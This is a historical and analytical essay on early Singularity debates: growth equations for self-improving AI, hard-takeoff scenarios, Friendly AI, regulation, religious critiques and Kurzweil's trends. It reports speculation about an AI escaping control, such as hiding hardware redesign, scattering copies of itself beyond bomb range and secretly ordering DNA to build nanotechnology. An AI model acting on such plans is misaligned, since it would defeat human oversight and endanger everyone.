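A shorter delay makes growth faster but not infinite. This is one reason a seed AI was a more promising idea than an AI that designs chips. A seed AI rewrites its own code, so it doesn't have to wait for a factory, and if it tests the new code on the same computer, the tests speed up too. It would still have to wait for any test that depends on the outside world, such as a chemical reaction or a conversation with a person.

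The series also assumes that research speeds up in proportion to computers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, later tested this assumption with a thought experiment about the chip maker Intel. He did not think chip progress would fall to the 1998 rate if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or become ten times faster if they were given sealed computers from 2018. Human engineers still think at human speed when their computers are faster. The series holds only if the researchers themselves run on the new machines, so the history of chip design cannot confirm it.

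### Growth equations and falling dominoes

A more general version of the argument uses the equation

dI/dt = kI^p.

Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the pace. The exponent p describes how strongly the system's present intelligence affects that rate. If p is less than 1, the system keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If p is 1, growth is exponential. Intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time only if p is greater than 1. If the starting intelligence is 1, that time is 1/((p − 1)k).

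The following figures are for a system that starts at 1 and initially improves at a rate of 10% a year.

| Exponent p | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite since year 10 | – |

After twenty years, the systems with exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 still look much alike. With the usual measurement error, it would be hard to tell which one would reach infinity in a finite time.

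In the doubling series without a factory, p is 2. A machine twice as fast does its research twice as fast, and each finished piece of research also adds twice as much speed, because it doubles a speed that is already twice as high. If a given amount of research instead added a fixed amount of speed, p would be 1 and growth would be exponential. The conclusion therefore depends on whether later doublings require more thought than earlier ones. Bostrom later divided the problem in a similar way. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to his book on the subject, reproduces his equation, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals the effort applied to improving the system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. A smarter system supplies more effort, but it may also have used up the easy improvements.

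On the lists, the argument was usually about chain reactions. In 1998, Yudkowsky described a loop involving intelligence, computing power, and the efficiency with which the AI turns power into intelligence. A smarter AI can make its code more efficient, which makes it smarter on the same hardware. The AI gets stuck if each gain in efficiency is too small to produce the next, but reaches what he called the "Transcend Point" if each gain leads to another at least as large. He wrote that the reaction could continue forever, become infinite in a finite time, or die out at a level unimaginably far above the human one, so his account, like Vinge's, did not require infinity.

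In 2002 he compared the process to dominoes. Looking at how hard one domino falls does not tell you how many will go down, since that depends on how they are arranged. Suppose each improvement triggers r others on average. One initial improvement then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If r is 0.5, there are two improvements in all, counting the first. If r is 0.9 there are ten, and if r is 0.99 there are a hundred. If r is 1 or above, the chain does not stop on its own. A small change in r near 1 can therefore turn a modest series of improvements into an endless one. Yudkowsky relied on this in September 1998. He reasoned that an increment of intelligence either can or can't sustain the reaction, and so predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks" instead of steady progress.

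The arithmetic supports the idea of a threshold but doesn't show how fast improvement would be. If r is 1.1 and each round of improvements takes ten years, the chain never stops, yet the first century produces fewer than twenty improvements. The sum also counts improvements without measuring their value. A program could find an endless series of changes, each half as valuable as the last, and its total gain would never exceed twice the gain from the first change.

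Nobody had measured p, k or r for a self-improving machine, because no machine had enough general intelligence to measure. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be after that. A few months earlier, in *how shall the singularity take off?*, Jones (2001) had asked the Extropians list to try to derive exact equations for the different models of takeoff. He suspected that the true equation might contain terms that had been zero at every growth rate in history, so no historical data could reveal them. Yudkowsky was still working on the problem in 2013, when *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* framed it as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and called it an open problem.

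A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, uses chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Its graph shows the ratings of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. This suggests diminishing returns. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time and every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A straight line in ratings therefore means that the odds of winning grew exponentially. People also programmed these machines, so the graph measures the returns to computing and human research, not to a program's work on itself.

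### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can increase. The equations represent it with one variable, I, as does Yudkowsky's 1998 loop. By 2002 he was describing intelligence as many interdependent parts, and a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes. He argued, citing Voss, that a spike in an ability such as learning or self-improvement would tend to raise the rest of the surface. This assumption is weaker and more plausible, since the AI doesn't have to be equally good at everything, but it still has to get better at improving AIs. If it became excellent at speeding up code but no better at inventing new designs, its progress would end when there was no slow code left.

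The view also assumes that software design is the main obstacle to better AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky rejected the belief that a few simple principles and enough hardware or knowledge would produce a mind, and predicted that a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of original design. If that is right, a machine that programs well has the skill that matters most. Yudkowsky called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence", although Goertzel thought programming would be a very hard skill for a machine to learn. But an AI might instead lack experience of the world or results from slow experiments, in which case it could write excellent code and still have to wait for information.

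This view assumes that the improvements will not run out early. Yudkowsky was optimistic because evolution produces poor designs, since it cannot plan several changes at once, and because chips have strengths that neurons lack. These are good reasons to think that better designs than the human brain exist, but in 2002 he left open whether an AI could find them in a chain, each making the next easier to see. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) later examined limits on computation that would restrict any such process. Such limits rule out infinite improvement, but they would not prevent a Singularity if they lie far enough above human ability.

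The view requires one system to be able to do all of this more or less alone, which Hanson disputed at length. The original text of *The Plan to Singularity* says that a true mind is "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" on a realistic budget. It proposes an open-source effort and a whole industry that would support itself by making software cheaper to write. After founding the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky added a note that replaces this plan with a seed AI built by a private team in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI. Nobody had built one in the meantime, so the case for a small team rested on theory. He kept the industry as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

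He also expected the finished AI to work as one mind. In 2002 he wrote that people cooperate on hard problems because they can't combine their brains into a bigger one. He contrasted the fair advantage six humans have over one human with the enormous advantage one human has over six chimpanzees. Given the choice, he thought, a project might never want to split its hardware among several AIs. The comparison holds if extra hardware produces a better mind, as the larger human brain did, but not if it only produces a faster one of the same kind.

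The last assumption is that enough hardware already exists. Yudkowsky was unsure about this in 1998. He thought a clumsy seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain just to be barely conscious. Once it learned to program as efficiently as the brain does, its old mind would fit into 1% of the hardware, leaving 99% for growth. An efficient seed AI might match a human on a tenth of the brain's power and have no room left to grow. It could then stay near the human level for years, while computers doubled in power two or three times, although he thought ten years was the upper limit.

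By May 2001 Yudkowsky was more definite. Jones had asked whether a seed AI created that year would find the world's computers insufficient. In *Re: making microsingularities*, Yudkowsky replied that the Internet held enough computing power "for transhumanity". If he was wrong, he added, the AI would just "hum around" without affecting society, so a slow Singularity was impossible either way. But this leaves out the efficient seed AI of his own 1998 analysis, which could match a human for up to ten years before taking off and would surely affect society in that time. His estimate of the hardware was also rough. A year later he put the human brain at millions to hundreds of millions of times the power of a personal computer, so matching one brain would have taken that many machines, even if they worked together without any loss.

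In 2002 Yudkowsky said he reversed ordinary conservatism by asking how soon things could conceivably happen instead of how late. This makes sense for planning safety measures, which should be ready before the earliest possible date. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) has a section on assumptions that are "conservative" for that purpose. But assuming a fast takeoff as a precaution gives no evidence that one is likely.

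### Hard takeoff as list members pictured it in 2002

Descriptions of hard takeoff on the Extropians list were more specific than the theory. In April 2002, after conversations at Extro 5, an Extropian conference, Jones described the hardest version he knew of. In this version, the new AI writes all the software it needs without human help in the last few minutes before the Singularity, then uploads every conscious being into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. He asked supporters of hard takeoff whether his description was right.

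Yudkowsky did not dispute the timescale of minutes, and replied that any superintelligence worthy of the name *could* do this. But the only person he knew of who had talked about uploading people against their will was Michael Anissimov, who had perhaps changed his mind. Yudkowsky thought forced uploading would violate Friendliness. Jones also wondered whether the people in the simulation would become suspicious when everything was ready for a runaway AI and none appeared. Yudkowsky answered sarcastically, "Suure AI has stagnated for fifty years. Suuuure."

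A list member named Robert, probably Robert Bradbury, argued that a superhuman AI would have to be concentrated in one place because signals cannot travel faster than light. It would then use so much power and give off so much heat that people could detect it and, if necessary, bomb it. Corbin (2002) answered in May that an ordinary office building could hold a lot of computing power, with a few floors set aside for redesigning the hardware in secret. He suggested that the AI "gets so smart so fast" that it has time to scatter small pellets of itself out of range of a hydrogen bomb, but he assumed this speed without arguing for it. Robert's point about heat still applies to an AI that needs months to become dangerous, since it would use a great deal of power during that time.

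To act outside its building, the AI would have to make things, which could bring back the delay that keeps the doubling series from reaching infinity. Yudkowsky estimated that delay in 2001. Laboratories would already synthesise any DNA sequence a customer ordered and turn it into protein. An AI that worked out how proteins fold could therefore design molecular machines, order the parts, and have nanotechnology in "three or four days with FedEx", or in one or two if it could spend millions of dollars unnoticed. He called this slightly optimistic. The estimate covers manufacture and delivery, but leaves almost no time to correct a design that fails on the first attempt. If every round of improvement needed a three-day order, the doublings would level off at one every three days, or about 120 a year.

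No physical process could keep that up for long. In May 2002, when Bradbury suggested that humanity might have about a thousand years to adapt gradually, Leitl accepted that there are limits on how fast anything material can grow, but thought exponential growth would still look very quick by present standards. In Leitl's view, machines that started with loose material in space, where gravity is weak, would not need many years to dim the Sun.

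## Why people wanted to bring the Singularity about

Many people who expected a self-improving machine to transform the world wanted this to happen as soon as possible, and some planned to build the machine themselves. Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of their reasons in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. Four of his nine principles define a Singularitarian, and the other five describe what he thought most Singularitarians believed, though none of those beliefs was required.

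### What people wanted from the Singularity

The first aim was to stop people from dying. In January 2001 Yudkowsky listed the points on which he had never changed his mind, beginning with the 150,000 people who died every day, or about 55 million a year. If a superintelligence could end death as soon as it existed, bringing the Singularity forward from 2010 to 2005 would save more than 270 million people. Yudkowsky also had a personal reason, since all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to stay that way.

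He also wrote in the *Principles* that he was working to stop child abuse, illiteracy, old age, poverty, tyranny and any other evil a reader cared to name: "All of it. Permanently." He added that this could never be a promise. He said little about how a superintelligence would end poverty, although he mentioned people who expected a mild Singularity in which much faster economic growth would end it. He thought these people should divide their efforts in about the same way as people who expected everyone to move into a private paradise inside a computer, which is only true if the same kind of project would lead to both outcomes.

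The most ambitious hope was what Yudkowsky called the "Apotheosis", a word that means becoming a god. Every human being would keep growing without end, in intelligence and strength of personality. He contrasted this with a future of mere physical pleasure, which he thought sterile. He accepted that the Apotheosis might be impossible, for example because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humans and might break them up for spare atoms.

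Yudkowsky's "ultimate reason" was more philosophical. People in the past had got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the arguments that would have corrected them. He believed that at least as many such arguments were still undiscovered, so his own generation was probably wrong too, and a greater intelligence might find the missing arguments. This is a reason to want smarter minds before knowing what those minds should do. But it assumes that a smarter mind would act on what it learned in a way that people would approve of if they understood it.

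### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was also in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world. Nanotechnology in Drexler's sense means machines that build things, potentially including weapons, molecule by molecule. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. Failure meant any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, and he thought a war fought with nanotechnology was the most likely cause.

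To find his deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at the current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, or perhaps earlier, and put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He thought money and programmers could speed up AI fairly easily, but that uploading was too far behind to catch up. He concluded that the project should aim to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He considered 2010 the probable deadline for beating nanotechnology, not the most likely date for the Singularity. In *SITE* (2000), his announcement of the plan, he called 2010 "the target date", assuming that work began soon. He estimated that the project could start with two programmers and about $100,000.

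Yudkowsky compared possible actions by their effects on the chances of different futures. In one example, the first action has a 30% chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity. The second lowers the chance of war by ten points, to 20%, and the chance of a Singularity by five, to 45%, so it is better if the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good. Yudkowsky said that he had never actually done the arithmetic, and used only rough rules that followed from it. One was that people should not sabotage a kind of Singularity they liked less, because fighting among themselves would make the war more likely.

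The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument was its prediction of war. He admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. He relied on arguments that nanoweapons would lack the features of nuclear weapons that had kept the Cold War stable. Those arguments are a reason for concern, but a poor basis for a deadline accurate to within a few years. Nobody had built such weapons by 2010, and nobody has since.

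Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead "inevitably" to a very short war across the whole planet, but he opposed any attempt to ban or regulate it. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon become a law against AI. He also thought that people who feared different technologies would waste their effort fighting each other, and he did not trust his own judgement enough to suppress other people's research.

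Yudkowsky's upbringing had some influence on this. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry, an example that also appears in the *Principles*. He grew up seeing regulators as successors to the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. In the *Plan*, he proposed opposing any regulation of AI and evading it if that failed, and he thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

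### "If it's going to happen anyway"

The idea of the Singularity could also make people less active. Yudkowsky (1997) reports in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* that the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg had warned the Extropians in December 1996 that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone would read about the Singularity and then just wait for it. Then a professor he knew, who was working on more efficient chickens, read "Staring into the Singularity" and said he might as well retire, since everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky persuaded him that feeding more people would help bring the Singularity closer. He conceded that Sandberg had been right about passivity, and asked the mailing list how to present the idea without causing it.

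Yudkowsky redefined "Singularitarian" to mean an activist, which excluded passive believers. On his rough scale of activism, a person who helped when an opportunity came up scored 25%, one who looked for opportunities scored 50%, and one who planned and created them scored 80%. In June 1999 he wrote that a futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals. He admitted in the *Principles* that for the moment activism might mean only waiting for something to do.

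On 7 April 1999, two days after Yudkowsky announced the Singularitarian mailing list, Lyle Burkhead asked the Extropians whether the Singularity would happen whatever any particular person did. Jason Spencer thought it was statistically inevitable somewhere in the universe, but hardly so on Earth. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely contingent", because self-copying nanomachines might eat the planet first. He saw only two stable outcomes in the long run, either a Singularity or somebody blowing up the planet.

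Burkhead then explained that if the Singularity was going to happen anyway, he saw no reason to spend his time and money on it. It made more sense to work on things that might not happen without him. On 9 April Dan Clemmensen replied, "The Singularity is inevitable, but its timing is not." He thought people should bring it forward if they could, because it would do little for anyone who died before it came. He also thought they were very likely in a race with some other catastrophe, such as a war, a plague or a comet. He doubted that people could influence what kind of Singularity they got, but if they could, he thought this would be "the last and most important job for humanity".

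The race argument contradicts his first sentence, because a Singularity that a comet could prevent is not inevitable. Both the race argument and the deaths argument are still replies to Burkhead, if one person's work can change the date. By Yudkowsky's figures, making the Singularity happen one day earlier would save 150,000 people, so even a small chance of doing that could justify a great deal of effort. All of this assumes the Singularity would be good for the people it reached.

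Worley drew a different conclusion from inevitability, writing in his FAQ that Singularitarians emphasized making the Singularity safe because they thought it was going to happen anyway. He was not consistent about inevitability either, since he also reported that their predictions ran from the time of writing to about 2030, and that most of them agreed that if it had not happened by then, some disaster had probably prevented it.

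### From speed to safety

At first Yudkowsky did not think making a superintelligence safe would require any extra work. He recalled in the *Principles* that he had once been sure "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that being super-ethical would mean being kind and loving. If so, a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right morality by itself, and programmers would only have to build it before somebody destroyed the world.

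By January 2001 Yudkowsky had changed three of his positions, which he listed in the message that begins with the daily deaths. He now thought that creating a friendly superintelligence could require extra effort, and that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity. He had also moved his expected date from 2025 to 2008, so his new concern about safety did not make him want to slow down.

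*Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky published that June, describes the extra work. Designers could not rely on keeping the AI ignorant or limited, because that would fail once it became intelligent enough. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could confine it by force. A list of approved actions would not be enough either, because the AI would have to handle situations its programmers had never imagined.

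One of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI that has to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the whole Solar System into computing equipment to do it. He pointed out that everyone who hears this story knows at once that the AI has done something unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might not need a perfect definition of friendliness from its programmers, and ideally would do the right thing even if all of them had got the definition wrong. But an AI could understand human judgements without having the goal of following them, so the programmers would still have to give it that goal.

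The daily deaths are a weaker argument for haste once safety is uncertain. About six billion people were alive in 2000, and just under 1% of them, 55 million, died each year. Counting only people already alive, a year's delay would therefore be justified if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Anyone arguing for speed has to show that delay would add to the danger, and Yudkowsky believed it would because of nanotechnology. Worley avoided choosing between speed and safety by arguing that research into the Singularity would make it both sooner and safer. This need not be true of all research, since a team could make an AI better at improving itself without learning how to keep its goals benevolent.

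Yudkowsky later concluded that even in 2001 he had not understood the problem. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he wrote that he had then thought of Friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure", and had not known whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He changed his mind when he began to see intelligence as a process that steers the future towards a narrow range of outcomes, and realised that with a suitable goal it could steer towards any outcome. The AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and left behind computers with no programs to run. He was embarrassed to have missed this for six years, which would put the realisation in 2003. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, also gives that year. But he warned that he was no longer sure of the order of events, or even the years, and said he couldn't stand reading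 his old writing.

His writing from the time mostly supports his account. In January 2001 he said only that extra effort *could* be necessary, and in the *Principles*, as revised that April, he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical. But "just to be sure" understates his concern in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake.

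He had also considered human extinction before 2003 and had been prepared to accept it. He wrote in the *Principles* that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better would be less pointless than dying of old age. He later realized that what replaced humanity might have no value at all. Worley had come close to this idea in the FAQ, which describes an AI that is told to love its creator and turns the universe into copies of him, but Worley called this a minor concern that any serious project would easily avoid.

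### Which values, and who should choose them

Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but by 2004 he thought its approach would probably fail. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) discussed how to prepare for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether fast or slow. Yudkowsky hoped to base an AI's values on "humaneness", the qualities people have when they are the way they wish they were. Goertzel suspected that neither such a complicated set of attitudes nor a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" would survive in a machine that kept rewriting itself. He also doubted that people wished for the right things. Most people, for instance, considered belief in God a good part of human nature, and he did not want to pass that belief on to a machine.

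Goertzel proposed a more abstract principle, "Voluntary Joyous Growth", under which an AI should maximise happiness, growth and choice. He added growth, meaning more numerous and more complex patterns in the universe, because an AI that cared only about happiness might replace everything with one endless orgasm. He added choice because humans are much less happy than a mind could be, so an AI that cared only about happiness and growth would have a reason to replace them. But choice was only one of the three values, and where the wishes of two beings conflict, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth, which would usually mean siding with a superintelligence over people.

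Goertzel called his claim that abstract principles last longer a strong feeling, and he hoped to test it on simple self-modifying programs. One reason to doubt it is that an AI that rewrites itself to achieve its goals has good reason to keep them, however complicated, since a new version with different goals would not achieve the original ones. A short principle could also keep its wording while the machine's concept of happiness changed completely.

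Goertzel's practical plan was more cautious than his philosophy. Researchers would study AIs below the human level as quickly as care allowed and explain the findings to the public. If self-improving machines looked too dangerous, they would build an "AI Big Brother", a machine somewhat smarter than people that did not improve itself and watched everyone to prevent dangerous research. If the risk looked acceptable, they would build the "AI Buddha", a self-improving machine that followed his principle. Unlike the race against nanotechnology, this plan gave people a point at which to stop and decide. It only works if the weaker machines are a good guide to the stronger ones and the takeoff is slow enough to leave time for a decision. Goertzel expected experiments on the weaker machines to be of limited value.

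Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate AI. In a message to SL4 on 26 May 2003, he distinguished three policies: banning AI, allowing it with regulation, and allowing it without regulation. He attributed the last to the Singularity Institute and most members of SL4. That description was fair to the institute, since the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation with a minus sign. Hibbard thought a ban was technically impossible and unlikely to win political support. He also thought an unsafe AI was almost certain without regulation, because powerful institutions would have selfish reasons to compromise on safety.

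List members objected that officials would be too stupid to understand their designs, and that regulation would slow honest projects while secret ones went ahead. Hibbard answered that the government had found very clever people for the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove to regulators that their machines were safe. He added that secret projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while cooperating ones could draw on enormous public budgets. He found it harder to answer the worry about countries without regulation, and could only hope that democracies would be richer and cooperate more by then. He did not want regulation to start yet, because nobody had built anything close to real intelligence.

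All of this depended on a slow takeoff. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, since the machines would need a lot of experience to become wise. He granted that regulation would come too late if the Singularity arrived before governments could react. His proposal for the AI's values was simpler than Yudkowsky's or Goertzel's. The machine would learn to make people happy, judging their happiness from their faces, voices and body language, which programs could already recognise to some extent. But the easiest way for a machine that learned from smiles to produce more of them might have little to do with making people happy.

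Yudkowsky later changed his view of regulation. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he said he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for long in a world full of computers. *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (Religion News Service, 2026) reports that in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". He now wants AI research to stop indefinitely, which is closer to the ban Hibbard rejected than to the regulation Hibbard wanted.

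### The charge that the goals are religious or elitist

Sandberg's warning about cultishness was an early version of a complaint that critics of the Singularity have made ever since. The blog exchange *Superlative Summary* (2007) includes the charge that Singularitarians are "religious cultists" with a doctrine of the end times, superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh. Scholars of religion have made related points about transhumanism as a whole. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) wrote that it gives technology religious significance, and Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, argue that it contains a religiously motivated hope for transcendence.

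The best-known recent version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their 2024 paper, which connects the pursuit of AGI with eugenics and the promise of utopia. Torres, who used to be a transhumanist, told Religion News Service that the bundle amounts to a "secular religion" that offers immortality, a paradise without suffering and even a kind of resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen.

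Yudkowsky had tried to keep religion out from the start. One of the four principles that define a Singularitarian is his rule that the Singularity must be a natural event. He allowed people to have religious motives, but asked them to mention these at most once and to keep them out of the engineering. The rule counters the idea that Singularitarians were waiting for a miracle, but not Torres's comparison, which concerns what they hoped for. A principle called "Apotheosis" makes that comparison easy to draw.

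The resemblance to religion does not show that the forecasts are wrong. People have always wanted to avoid death, so a medicine that prevented it would also fulfil an old religious hope. Some defenders do not mind the comparison. In *Technological Singularity as Religious* (2011), Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, objected to the assumption that religion is a weakness. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replied to Torres that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least 1933. Brennan added, "I'm all for religion," if working together for a better world makes a community a religion.

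The accusation matters more if it means that believers would not change their minds. Yudkowsky changed his about the morality of superintelligence and about opting out, and he wrote in the *Principles* that nobody, including himself, had authority over other Singularitarians. But when he decided that safety needed extra work, he kept nearly the same plan. In 2008 he accused himself of having found new justifications for it as the old ones failed.

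TESCREAL is also too broad to establish much about the mailing lists. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the idea is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that little of what is happening in AI makes sense outside this framework, which goes much further than the history of a few lists can support. The people and ideas do overlap, though, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that Singularitarians had inherited their ideas from transhumanism and extropianism.

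The charge of elitism has more support in the documents. Many of the people on the lists distrusted government, and in *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) wrote that the Extropians wanted to get rid of it. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that the safest path to the Singularity relied on nobody outside "the technophilic minority" hearing about it and believing it. He doubted that this would work, so he thought the question of leaving out "the average guy" was "somewhat moot". In the FAQ, Worley asked frightened readers to work on making the project safe instead of blocking it. Even Goertzel, who wanted to persuade the public, thought one advantage of AGI was that a small group could build it and change the world whether or not most people approved.

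Yudkowsky replied with a principle he called Globalism, which required a Singularitarian to want the Singularity for everyone and to be willing to share whatever fate it brought to most people. Someone who planned to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind was not a Singularitarian. He rejected the idea that a person's fate should depend on their "native intellectual talents", and wrote that if such people took over the word "Singularitarian", others would correctly call Singularitarians Nazis. This directly answers the comparison with eugenics, at least as far as his own aims went. But Globalism gave other people no say in whether to take the risk, and until Yudkowsky changed his mind about opting out, he had not expected them to be able to refuse the outcome either.

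## Kurzweil's account of the Singularity as the result of exponential trends

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both hoped to bring about the Singularity by building a particular machine. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked on programs that read print and recognise speech, expected it to come from technological trends that had already lasted a century or more, regardless of who built which machine. He made this argument in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). J. R. Molloy copied a version of it to the Extropians list in February 2001, so list members could read it more than four years before *The Singularity Is Near* came out in September 2005.

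### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thought most forecasters underestimate long-term progress because they assume it will continue at its present pace. A short piece of an exponential curve looks almost straight, so the acceleration is hard to notice from recent experience.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns applies to any evolutionary process, in which he included both biological evolution and technology. Each stage supplies better tools for the next, so the stages get shorter. In his chronology, the first cells took billions of years, the main steps of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. Paradigm shifts, his term for fundamental changes of method, took a century or two by AD 1000 and only a few years by 2001. In a second feedback, people spend more on improving a technology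 as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil accepted that progress within one paradigm follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off as the method reaches its limits. He argued that a new paradigm then takes over, and that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. His main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

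The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suggested that Kurzweil chose points to fit his curves. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier imagined that some calculator from 1901 gave better value than a computer from 2001. That reply works well for computers, whose speed and price anyone can look up, but less well for the chronology from cells to the World Wide Web, because someone has to decide which events count as paradigm shifts, and people remember more of the recent ones.

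Kurzweil expected the fifth paradigm to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but in 2026 computers still run on silicon integrated circuits rather than nanotubes. Computing power has kept growing anyway, partly because chip designers have improved integrated circuits more than he expected.

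He also gave a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people design the next ones. Together these give

dV/dt = kV.

This is the growth equation from the debate about seed AI with an exponent of 1, so V grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Kurzweil then let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, which changes the equation to dV/dt = kNV. The solution is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. It is extremely steep but still finite at every date. (He made a slip in the algebra, and the formula he derived has an exponent that grows only with the square of time. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data is a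 true double exponential.)

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles roughly every ten years. He did not write out the sum, but he seems to have credited each decade with the rate reached at its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240:

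20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years.

The same method gives Kurzweil's claim that the next hundred years of progress would take only 25 calendar years, since the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second brings 40, and half of the third brings another 40. If the rate instead rises smoothly within each decade, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred take 30 calendar years.

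The historian Michael Bess calls this kind of reasoning absurd in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books. He starts from Kurzweil's 2005 claim that all the progress of the twentieth century would take twenty years at the rate of 2000, and that the same amount would happen again in fourteen years, then again in seven. If the intervals keep halving, a century's worth of change would soon fit into eight hours. The intervals 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … add up to 28 years from 2000, so progress would become infinite in 2028.

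But a rate that doubles every ten years does not produce this series. Successive blocks of twenty years' progress would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second block takes about half as long as the first, which may be why halving looks like the rule. But the third takes two-thirds as long as the second, and each later block shortens by a smaller proportion. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, added that the word "singularity" was meant to suggest a black hole's event horizon, not a point of infinity.

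The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring progress. Computing speed per dollar did grow exponentially, but that does not establish that progress in general doubles every decade. Hanson's objection to Vinge, that computers had become vastly faster without much change in economic growth, also applies to Kurzweil.

### From the brain's computing power to the Singularity

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this level by 2010, and they did so around 2012. He also predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023, and the computing power of ten billion brains by 2049. Because the growth he projected is so steep, an error of a factor of 100 in his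 estimate of the brain's power would shift the dates by only about six years.

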